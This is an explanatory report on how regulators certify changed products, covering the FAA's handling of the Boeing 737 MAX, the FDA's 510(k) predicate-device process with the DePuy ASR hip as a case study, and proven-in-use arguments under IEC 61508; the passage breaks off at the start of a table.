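The review's main recommendation on changed products was to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. The depth of the assessment would depend on how much the change could affect the aircraft. The members also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in the latest rules. The manufacturer would then have to change the design or apply for a new type certificate.

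The review was thorough but limited. Its members met for four weeks in total, including two spent on compliance documents that Boeing held, and examined only the flight control system and its connections. The recommendations are a collection of members' views and did not need everyone's agreement. The team's findings are therefore good evidence about MCAS but weaker evidence about how well the process works for changed aircraft in general.

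### Would a new type certificate have prevented the crashes?

After the crashes, the Secretary of Transportation appointed a Special Committee to review FAA certification. In January 2020 the committee rejected the idea that the type of certificate had mattered. It had asked a wide range of people whether applying for a new type certificate would have brought more scrutiny or produced a safer airplane, and it reported that every expert said it would not.

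There is a good argument for this view. MCAS was a new function, so the changed-product rule did not excuse Boeing from showing that it was safe. The mistakes were in how people did that work. They assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, failed to communicate as MCAS became more powerful, and relied on oversight in which Boeing employees acted for the FAA. All of these mistakes could also happen when certifying a new design.

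Boeing's 787 is evidence that similar certification failures can occur with a new design. Regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires. The NTSB later found that Boeing's safety assessment contained flawed assumptions, that FAA oversight was inadequate, and that both the FAA and Boeing's authorized representatives failed to identify critical deficiencies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw close parallels with the MAX.

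The NTSB's work on the MAX also supports the Special Committee. It noted in September 2019 that the guidance on assessing pilots' responses to failures dated from 1988 and that researchers had probably developed better methods. It was concerned that certification still did not require such methods for functions like MCAS on newly certified designs. If so, certifying the MAX as a new type would have relied on the same 1988 guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA needed to update its guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures.

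One Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called the Special Committee's conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a June 2020 letter to a Senate committee. He said the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features, such as crew-alerting systems, and had severely limited the human factors evaluation. His accusations of deception in the same letter are harder to check, but he was right about the alerts, since Boeing could ask to keep the old ones only because it was changing an existing airplane.

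The Special Committee's evidence was also fairly weak. The committee asked people to predict the outcome of a certification that never took place, and many experts in aircraft certification have spent their careers in the system they were judging. The committee itself went some way toward the critics' position by recommending more consideration of how a changed item interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how multiple changes over time affect the crew's ability to fly safely.

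A new type certificate would probably not have caught the dependence on a single sensor, because the people assessing it would have worked under the same assumptions about pilots. It would have required a modern alerting system, which might have helped the crews. It would also have removed much of Boeing's reason to minimise differences from the older 737 and play down MCAS, because Boeing could not have expected airlines to fly a new airplane with their existing 737 pilots without simulator training.

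This comparison leaves out the effect on Boeing's original decision. If regulators had required a new type certificate, Boeing might have built the new airplane it was planning in 2011, or kept selling the old one for longer. Either choice could have prevented these crashes without improving certification itself.

### The 2020 reform act and the last two MAX models

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and human factors evaluations. The Act also set a deadline after which the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. In December 2022, as the deadline approached, two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still awaiting approval. Congress waived the deadline for both and instead required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, according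 to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

The resulting law is stricter for future derivatives than the changed-product rule. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), it bars the agency from issuing new or amended certificates for transport airplanes without a suitable crew-alerting system if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020. A manufacturer that applies now therefore can't seek an exception to this requirement on grounds of cost, as Boeing did for the MAX.

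The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after more than four years of delays (Slotnick, 2026, *FAA certifies smallest Boeing 737 MAX after years of delays*). It first required updates to the flight control software and the crew-alerting system, as well as a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. That addresses the criticism of delegated oversight, although the agency was describing its own performance.

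The MAX 10's certification followed on 20 October 2026. Boeing (2026) reported nearly 1,000 test flights, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* described it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, though Congress had waived the crew-alerting deadline for it. Its main new feature is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which includes a "synthetic" estimate of the angle, calculated from other measurements, to check the sensors against. Pilots can also switch off stall and overspeed warnings, so that a false alarm doesn't continue throughout an emergency.

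Both airplanes received amended type certificates. The FAA therefore kept the derivative route and looked more closely at the parts that had failed, roughly as the Special Committee's view would suggest. It is too early to judge the result from experience, because Boeing expects to begin delivering the MAX 10 in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Airlines have ordered 1,555 of them.

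Certification of the MAX 10 also triggered two deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue an original airworthiness certificate, the approval that each airplane needs, to a MAX whose design lacks the angle-of-attack and warning improvements or their equivalents. Existing airplanes may fly without them until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, though they already have the changes Boeing made to MCAS.

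## When does the FDA treat a new or changed device as equivalent to an old one?

The FAA checks a changed aircraft against a set of rules, and most of the arguments are about which edition of the rules applies. In a 510(k) review, the FDA instead compares a new medical device with an existing one, called the predicate. The predicate can be an earlier model from the same company or a competitor's product. If it is a competitor's, the company making the comparison doesn't have the predicate's test reports.

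### Device classes

Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by how much regulation is needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, reporting and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. A device belongs in class III if regulators know too little to say that these controls would be enough, and the device supports life, helps prevent serious harm to health or may pose an unreasonable risk. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

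A device introduced since 28 May 1976 is in class III by default, whatever its risk. If its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device that doesn't need premarket approval, called a predicate, the FDA gives it the same class and requirements as the predicate. Most class I devices are exempt from this step. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to classify it through the De Novo procedure. The newly classified device can then be a predicate for others.

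O'Reilly (2019), who helped negotiate the 1976 law, writes in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that substantial equivalence was meant as a temporary bridge between newer devices and those already on sale. It is still in use fifty years after the law passed. The negotiators also resisted copying the cost and complexity of drug approval.

### The FDA's questions, applied to a knee implant

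The legal test is in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, section 360c(i) of Title 21. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate and either the same or different technological characteristics. If they are different, they must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's information must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. Congress defined "different" as a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, so two devices with small differences can still count as technologically the same.

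The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for manufacturers and reviewers, presents this test as a flowchart. One of its examples is a hypothetical knee implant with a new coating called X.

The FDA first asks whether the predicate, the existing device that the new one is compared to, is legally marketed. The company names knee implant A, which has a different coating from its own implant and is legally on sale, so the review continues.

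Next, the FDA asks whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. Their indications for use, the diseases and patients each device is for, may still differ. A new indication becomes a new intended use only if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or could make a known one significantly worse. The knee implant passes, but it would probably have failed if every earlier knee implant had been uncoated, because a coating changes how the implant stays in place.

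Another of the FDA's examples does fail at this point. A maker has clearance for a device that destroys heart tissue and wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The old evidence still shows that the device can destroy tissue. But treating the condition requires long lines of scar in a maze-like pattern, which adds risks, and only a study of patients can show that the treatment works. The FDA therefore requires premarket approval. In the terms used for the pump with the new motor, the design is much the same but the operating conditions have changed.

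The FDA judges a device's intended use from the labelling the maker proposes, which may not match how doctors use it. If the FDA expects a harmful use that the label leaves out, it can require a statement about that use. It must still find the device equivalent if the maker adds the statement and the device passes the rest of the test.

The third question is whether the devices have the same technological characteristics. If they do, the FDA finds them equivalent without asking further questions. The answer for the knee is no, because coating X has a different chemical profile from coating A.

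The FDA then asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, meaning questions that are a significant concern for the new device but did not apply to the predicate. For coating X, the FDA asks whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant holds. Both questions also applied to coating A, so the review continues.

One example of a different question comes from biological indicators, which hospitals use to check that a steriliser has worked. The predicate contains natural bacterial spores and gives a signal if any survive. The new version contains bacteria genetically engineered to glow when they make a particular enzyme. Some of them could survive without carrying enough of the added DNA to glow, and the hospital would then mistake a contaminated load for a sterile one. Nobody testing the old indicator had reason to look for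 this, so the FDA would find the new one not equivalent.

This question serves roughly the same purpose as the FAA's threshold for a new type certificate, which also depends on whether the old methods of proof suit the new product. According to the FDA, devices rarely fail at this step. Perhaps makers with doubtful cases choose another route, or reviewers are reluctant to call a question different.

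Finally, the FDA asks whether the company's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show equivalence. The company can support its choice of tests by citing a hip implant that already uses coating X as a "reference device", though the hip can't be the predicate. The hip is a suitable reference because its coating stays in contact with the body for as long as the knee's would and needs the same mechanical tests. The FDA might not accept methods from a coated heart implant in the same way. Even if the company uses the hip's test methods, it still has to show that the coated knee is as safe and effective as its predicate.

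If the data are insufficient, the company can submit again with better data. If the device has no valid predicate, has a different intended use from its predicate, or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the company has to seek premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, De Novo classification.

### How much evidence the comparison takes

Very few submissions rely on descriptions alone. Most makers also have to supply test results, usually from bench tests and sometimes from animal tests. In 2014 the FDA's main device office was asking for clinical data, meaning data from patients, in fewer than 10 percent of submissions. Congress lets the agency ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence. The FDA may still want tests on patients for some software changes, such as a change to how a blood pressure monitor analyses readings, because other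 tests may not show that the new version performs like the previous one.

Even when the data are good, the FDA judges a new device relative to its predicate. To clear a new home blood glucose meter, for example, the FDA compares both its readings and the predicate's with those of an accurate laboratory instrument and checks that the two meters perform equally well. Home meters have a fairly high error, so a new one may match its predicate and still have considerable error.

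A new device can be "as safe" as its predicate even if some of its risks are higher. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains that the two devices don't need the same balance of benefits and risks. If the new device's risk is higher but its benefit is at least as great, reviewers may weigh the two.

### How comparisons form a chain

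Once the FDA clears the knee with coating X, that knee is a legally marketed device. Another company can cite it as the predicate for a knee with coating Y, and a third can cite that knee for one with coating Z. The FDA compares each knee with its own predicate and need not go back to the knee with coating A, or to whatever knee was on sale in 1976. Makers often choose a recently cleared predicate, but the law lets them use almost any legally marketed class I or II device, however old.

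Small losses can add up along such a chain. Suppose each of four successive knee implants grips the bone 5 percent less well than the one before, a loss too small for the tests to detect. Each new knee would appear as good as the last, but the fourth would have only about 81 percent of the original grip. The FDA's questions would reveal a sudden change in what the device is or does, but they are less suited to detecting a slow decline.

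The FDA limits how companies combine predicates. A company cannot use a "split predicate", which means matching the intended use of one device and the technology of another that has a different intended use. The device must pass the first four questions using a single predicate. A company may cite several predicates that share an intended use, as with a dialysis catheter whose external part resembles one predicate and whose tip resembles another.

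The problem of containment arises again when a device combines several functions. The FDA would accept a patient monitor that combines several measurements, each with its own predicate, on the assumption that no measurement interferes with the others. The separate predicates can't rule out interference, because none of them contained the other instruments.

A flawed device can also remain in the chain of predicates. Under the U.S. Code, a device can't be a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. The statute has no such rule for a device that its own maker withdrew. The FDA has encouraged companies to state whether their predicate was ever recalled for a design fault, but its 2014 guidance made this optional.

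### When a company changes its own device

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) (reproduced by FindLaw), a company that already sells a device must submit it for clearance again only if it makes a significant change to the design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could" significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company can't skip the submission just because it hasn't yet measured an effect.

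The device maker makes this decision itself, and if it concludes that its change is minor, it can sell the modified device. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, only proposes whether a change is significant, and the FAA decides. According to JD Supra, a new submission is costly and slow, but going without one can lead to a recall or prosecution.

The FDA issued guidance on the threshold in 1997 and tried to tighten it with an update in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), manufacturers claimed that the update would increase the number of submissions exponentially, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it. Manufacturers had an interest in predicting a large increase, and Congress acted before anyone could test the prediction.

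The FDA replaced the 1997 guidance with *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) and issued a companion for software and firmware, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which was not meant to change policy much. According to the law firm AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, the general guidance explains how to use a risk assessment to decide whether to submit a 510(k), and how to document the decision.

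When a company decides not to seek new clearance for a modified device, it explains in an internal memo, often called a letter to file, why the old clearance still covers the device. The FDA does not review this memo before the device goes on sale, so the memo's reliability depends on how well the company identified the affected functions. If an engineer missed the link between a pump's motor and its blocked-line alarm, the memo would contain the same mistake.

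If the company does submit, the FDA focuses on the modifications and asks whether the device is still as safe and effective as its predicate. A company modifying its own device may be able to use a Special 510(k), a shorter submission that relies on summaries of the checks the company made under its design procedures. For some devices, the FDA can also authorise future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

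### What a clearance says about safety

The FDA clears a device under 510(k) but does not approve it. A company misbrands its device if it implies that complying with the 510(k) rules means the device is officially approved, according to FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, which reproduces the regulation.

The FDA says that safety still underlies every clearance. Premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, while a 510(k) review relies partly on the agency's earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. If the predicate is safe enough and the new device is as safe, the new device is safe enough too. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on a well-supported finding for the first device in the chain of predicates. Many chains start with a device that was already on sale in 1976. The FDA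 classified these devices by type, with advice from expert panels, after they had reached patients.

The Supreme Court took a less generous view of 510(k) clearance in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), a case about a pacemaker wire that failed after reaching the market by that route. The Court let the patient sue under state law, reasoning that the FDA had looked for equivalence rather than safety, and that neither the wire's design nor the older designs behind it had been formally reviewed for safety. The two views are compatible, since the FDA describes what a clearance implies when the predicate is sound, and the Court pointed out that a clearance does not establish that the predicate is sound.

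## How safe have devices cleared by comparison proved to be?

The Supreme Court pointed out in Medtronic v. Lohr that a clearance does not establish that the predicate is safe, but how often patients are harmed as a result is a separate question. Researchers have studied that question by tracing the chains of predicates behind failed devices and by looking for patterns in recall records. One of the best-documented failures is a hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson.

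### The DePuy ASR hip

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fixes a cup into the pelvis and a stem into the thigh bone, and a ball on top of the stem turns inside the cup. In a metal-on-metal hip, the ball and the surface it rubs against are both metal. DePuy introduced its metal-on-metal Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in 2003 for an operation that caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. A second version, the ASR XL, was for total hip replacement, and the FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013).

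In the hips that went wrong, the metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles into the patient's blood. *Framing the failure of medical implants* reports that patients felt unexplained pain, and that blood tests showed the capping version might be failing even in people who felt none. A failed implant usually has to be replaced in a second operation, called a revision. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales, which records hip operations and their outcomes, reported that about 13 percent of ASR XL hips had needed a revision within five years. This was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

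DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 patients had received one or the other by then. If 13 percent of them needed a revision within five years, that would be about 12,000 second operations, though the two versions may have failed at different rates.

Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, which usually need premarket approval. But the 1976 law let types of class III device that were already on sale use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. Nineteen types of class III device could still reach patients through 510(k) in December 2012.

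### Ninety-five ancestors

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg reconstructed the ASR XL's family tree from the FDA's public database and from documents they obtained through its freedom of information office. The tree went back more than five decades and contained 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 balls and sleeves.

The FDA's review had focused on three features of the new hip: a porous surface that bone could grow into, the metal-on-metal joint, and unusually large balls, 57 to 63 millimetres across. Each feature had its own set of predicates, but no device in the tree had all three features.

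Most of the hip implants cited for the porous surface were not metal-on-metal, so their records could show that bone grew into it but not how a metal-on-metal joint would wear. Part of the evidence for the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which a metal ball turns against the patient's own cartilage. The ASR XL's ball turned against metal, so the operating conditions had changed.

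The predicates for the metal-on-metal joint led back to three hips that surgeons used before 1976, the McKee–Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients with them were much more likely to need a revision, so the baseline for the comparison was faulty.

A better-tested metal-on-metal hip, the original Metasul, was available for comparison. Good clinical evidence supported it, but its cup had a layer of polyethylene inside and its balls were no more than 32 millimetres across. Its record was therefore of little use in judging a solid metal cup with a ball nearly twice as wide.

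Even if every predicate had been sound, separate comparisons could not have shown how the three features would behave together. A larger ball, for example, slides further against its cup with each step, which matters more when both surfaces are metal. The 737 MAX posed a similar problem because its engines, software and sensor also affected one another.

The FDA has since closed part of this route by banning split predicates. It proposed the ban in a 2011 draft and kept it in its 2014 guidance (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Issues Guidance on 'Substantial Equivalence' Process*). But Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg use the term more broadly than the FDA, for any set of devices that each supply one feature, even if they share an intended use. The FDA's ban might rule out the partial hip implants as predicates, but probably not the porous cups, because they were also for total hip replacement.

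### Would a trial have caught the fault?

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem with the ASR hip, because the problem appeared early. In the Australian registry, surgeons replaced ASR hips at 2.62 times the rate of other conventional total hips between nine months and a year after surgery, after adjustment for age and sex (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 4.11). The gap later widened sharply.

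A registry can detect a difference that early because it covers so many patients. Few hips of any kind fail in the first year, so a trial would need many volunteers to detect it. The difference was much easier to see by five years, when roughly 13 percent of the new hips had failed, against 3 percent of the others. A trial with about 110 patients in each group would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That is a small trial, but the company would have waited more than five years for the result, and patients would have waited as long for the new hip if it had turned out to be better.

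The strongest argument against requiring a trial for every change is that most changes are much smaller than the step from a 32-millimetre hip ball to a 60-millimetre one, and a trial large enough to detect a small difference would often cost more than the change is worth. A long trial also keeps the old design in use, including any faults the change was meant to fix. The argument is much weaker for a permanent implant with an untested combination of features, because replacing a defective hip takes another operation.

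Moving such devices to premarket approval, a stricter process, would not guarantee a good trial. Redberg told UCSF (2013), her university's news service, that premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials and that high-risk devices should have to go through both.

The alternative is to release a device and monitor it closely, but this works only if somebody does the monitoring and acts on the results. The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the XL, and for the XL in September 2008. DePuy withdrew the XL from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide only in 2010. On 6 May 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).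 By then the ASR had been off the market for about nine months.

### What recall records show

The ASR attracted attention because it failed, so it can't show how cleared devices perform in general. Recalls give a broader picture. In a Class I recall, the most serious kind, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through 510(k) and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1 percent had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall, and 48.1 percent later served as predicates for other devices. The law allows recalled devices to serve as predicates because most recalls are voluntary, and a maker's own recall does not disqualify a predicate.

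The researchers also found that descendants of recalled devices were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as descendants of devices that had no recall, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*. The risk rose further in later generations, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*.

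The 44.1 percent applies only to devices that were themselves recalled, which are a small minority of 510(k) devices. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* opened by wrongly reporting that more than two in five devices authorized through 510(k) had recalled predicates. Most regulated devices in the United States come to market through 510(k), so 156 serious recalls in five years is not many, and it means little that most recalled devices are 510(k) devices.

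The practical size of the sixfold difference depends on how often devices with unrecalled predicates are recalled. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 of those devices had a Class I recall, about six in 1,000 devices with recalled predicates would have one. That is still a serious difference for a heart pump, but it doesn't mean that a device with a recalled predicate will probably fail.

Kadakia said the results showed that using unsafe devices as the basis for new ones increases the risk to patients. This may be true, but the study was cross-sectional, so it can show an association without showing its cause. An infusion pump can injure someone in more ways than a thermometer can, and pumps tend to have other pumps as predicates, so recalls would cluster in families of pumps even if no pump inherited a fault. Recalls would also cluster if a company with poor quality control cited its own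 earlier products as predicates.

A second study in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023), started with cleared devices and examined whether the characteristics of their predicates were associated with the probability of a recall. Both studies linked recalls to problematic predicates, according to Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, a trade report. Everhart and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory, and it has the same difficulty establishing cause as the first study. Regulators can still use the association without knowing the cause. If a recalled predicate is a warning sign, a reviewer has a reason to ask for more evidence, whether the new device inherited the fault or its maker is careless.

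Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A recall can result from a manufacturing or labelling error, which is weak evidence about a later device that shares only the design. A maker that reports problems promptly may have more recalls than one that doesn't. A bad device can also go out of use without being recalled, as the three old hips seem to have done. The figures could therefore overstate or understate how many faults pass down a chain.

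*Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (American College of Cardiology, 2024) summarises a study of how much testing heart and blood vessel devices with Class I recalls had undergone. Few had been tested before or after they reached the market, and none of the 510(k) devices had been subject to postmarket surveillance. The recalls affected thousands of patients a year. The findings suggest that the FDA did not make up for light testing of these devices before clearance by monitoring them closely afterwards. Because the study covered only recalled devices, it can't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

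### When the ancestor did not use AI

A chain of predicates can also include devices that use different technologies. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicates of AI-based devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these AI-based devices originated from devices that did not use AI.

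This doesn't show that any of these devices is unsafe. A program that measures the heart on a scan by machine learning might reasonably cite one that uses fixed rules, since both have the same purpose and a reviewer can compare their measurements with an expert's. But the older program's record can't reveal errors that come from training. For example, a program trained on scans from one brand of scanner may do badly on another brand, a problem the fixed rules might not have had. The maker needs to test the new program on a suitable range of patients and equipment, whatever earlier devices it cites.

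By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 AI-based devices. In October 2026 it said its priorities for the coming year included finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also planned draft advice on generative AI.

### The FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

The FDA can't forbid companies from using recalled devices as predicates without a change in the law, but it can advise them to choose better ones. One of the researchers in the Kadakia study said the problem lay with the law rather than the agency.

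In 2018 the FDA first considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with old predicates, perhaps those more than ten years old, to push companies towards newer ones. After public comments, it concluded that age was a poor way to judge a predicate. There may be years of evidence about how an old implant lasts in the body, while a recent predicate is often better for a device with software because it is more likely to have modern security features.

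The FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (September 2023) asks companies to consider four things. A company should prefer a predicate whose maker tested it by well-established methods, such as those in a recognised standard. The predicate should have performed as expected in use, which the company can check in the FDA's databases of injuries and malfunctions. It should have no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and no recall for a design fault.

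In one of the FDA's examples, a company making a coronary guidewire, a thin wire that helps a doctor steer instruments into the heart's arteries, finds four possible predicates. The first has frequent reports of fractures, the second has had a design-related recall, and the third passed tests that the FDA has since replaced. The company chooses the fourth, which has none of these problems. In another example, the maker of a spinal implant chooses a predicate with 15 years on the market over one with three, because its longer use has established its safety.

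A company can still use a recalled predicate if it has no alternative. The maker of a bone sonometer, which assesses bone with ultrasound, has only one possible predicate, and that device has had a design-related recall. The FDA recommends that the company state this in its public summary and explain how it changed its own device to avoid the fault and how it tested the changed device.

This would improve on the optional statement about recalls in the 2014 guidance, because companies would be asked to explain a recall as well as report it. It would also give outside researchers much better material than Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg had. But the advice covers only the immediate predicate in the chain, so a company making a new metal-on-metal hip could follow all of it without learning why surgeons stopped using the McKee–Farrar. Companies following the draft would search the FDA's recall database,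 which only includes recalls classified since November 2002.

Companies also have commercial reasons for choosing particular predicates. Emily Cox Pahnke, Tiona Zuzul and Michael Howard studied 239 venture-backed firms whose first devices were cleared between 2001 and 2019. Firms that compared their first device with a small set of established products tended to get clearance sooner, according to Market Business News' *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times*. For a second device, citing the firm's own first one was associated with the fastest clearance. The study did not measure safety. A firm may well understand its own product best, but if the first device has a hidden fault, this route could carry it into the second.

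Even if finalized, the draft would not change the legal test, and companies would be free to ignore it. It was still a draft in March 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the "under construction" list, for documents the agency means to develop as resources permit, rather than on either list of documents it intends to publish that year. The FDA aims to act on 80 percent of its device drafts within three years of the end of public comment and on all of them within five. Comments on this one closed on 6 December 2023, so the five-year target falls in December 2028. The FDA could meet that target by withdrawing the draft.

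## When does a record of safe use count as evidence of safety?

The FDA's draft guidance on choosing a predicate device treated 15 years on the market as better evidence than three. How much better depends on how many people used the device, in what conditions, and whether anyone recorded the failures. Industrial safety engineers have specified in more detail what a record of use must contain, and how long it must be, before they may rely on it.

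### IEC 61508 and its safety levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, which allows proven-in-use arguments, applies to systems that carry out safety functions. These are specific protective actions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor gets too hot. Many industries now have their own safety standards. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, engineers therefore use IEC 61508 mainly to develop products, such as process instruments and programmable controllers, for those industries.

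The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum failure rate. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, the limit is on failures per demand, meaning per occasion when it has to act. At SIL 1 it must fail on fewer than one demand in 10, and each higher level cuts the limit tenfold, to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, the limits run from one failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

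A component can fail because it wears out or because its design is faulty. Engineers can estimate wear by testing many copies, but every copy of a faulty design has the same fault. Route 1S, the usual protection against design faults, is a development process that meets all the standard's requirements. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes Route 2S, which uses the proven-in-use argument, as the route for a component that its maker developed in some other way but that has a lot of operating experience.

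That argument can't replace the other requirements. According to Omron, an automation equipment maker, the engineer still has to calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, meet the standard's limits on how the hardware is arranged, and show that the system responds properly when it detects a fault.

### What the record has to contain

Plant operators may be tempted to claim proven in use when they want to keep an instrument their staff know well, or when they cannot find one already assessed under the standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns that the requirements are "very demanding" and lists the minimum evidence.

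The record has to belong to an identified version of the product. The plant needs the maker's log of firmware revisions and evidence of how the maker controls quality and tracks configurations. If the maker revised the firmware halfway through a ten-year record, the record covers two versions, and whether the earlier years count as evidence for the later version is a separate question.

The old use also has to be "clearly comparable" with the new one. Omron says the engineer has to cover any difference in conditions with analysis and tests. For example, ten years of good service on a clean water line do not show that a pressure sensor will work on a line carrying slurry, which can clog its inlet.

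Somebody must also have recorded the failures. The 61508 Association asks for a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure shuts the plant down when nothing is wrong, so everyone notices it. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act, and this stays hidden until the next emergency or test. An informal record will therefore tend to miss the dangerous failures, which matter most.

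The plant also needs enough documented hours in use. It can pay a supplier to do the assessment, but it keeps overall responsibility for the result.

### Where the rules are

The main proven-in-use requirements are in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 of the standard. Part 3, which covers software, refers to the same clause under the name Route 2S. But Part 2 covers complete systems and their hardware, and excludes software. To fix this mismatch, the IEC published a technical specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), with explicit requirements for reusing existing software. The specification allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

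A third edition of the whole standard is close to publication. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3* shows that the new Part 3 includes the 2016 requirements and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4, the levels of protection against design faults that correspond to the two highest SILs. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording and examples in Annex D of Part 7, which gives guidance on calculating how much operating experience is enough. Proven in use is not among the main changes listed for Part 2. Genorma gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Until then the 2010 edition applies.

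Two related standards have versions of the same argument. IEC 61511, for the process industries, calls it "prior use", and the 61508 Association describes its requirements together with those of IEC 61508. The 2026 pack of IEC 61511 still contains the 2016 requirements with a 2017 amendment, according to Standards.ie's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026). ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has a proven-in-use argument in clause 14 of Part 8. Carmakers can collect experience far faster than a chemical plant can, since a million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate a million hours daily. But a driver may never report a fault if the warning light goes out after a restart.

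### How many failure-free demands are enough?

Suppose a safety function has the same probability p of failing on every demand, independently of the other demands. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p and N demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small.

An engineer who has seen N demands and no failures wants to rule out a failure probability of p or worse. A component that bad could still have produced a clean record by luck, but the chance of this is at most about e^(−pN). The engineer chooses a confidence level C, often 95 percent, and collects enough demands to bring that chance down to 1 − C. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 1 − C and solving for N gives:

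N = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95 percent confidence that a component's probability of failure per demand is below p, an engineer needs about 3/p demands without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, that is about 30,000 demands, or 46,000 for 99 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, a component exactly at the limit would still pass one time in twenty.

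The same formula works for continuous functions, with hours in place of demands. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours without a failure. One unit running nonstop would need some 34,000 years to log that many hours, while the million cars would need 300 days.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculated the required demands and hours at each limit in the standard. At 95 percent confidence they are:

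| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands | Limit per hour | Clean hours | Years for one unit |
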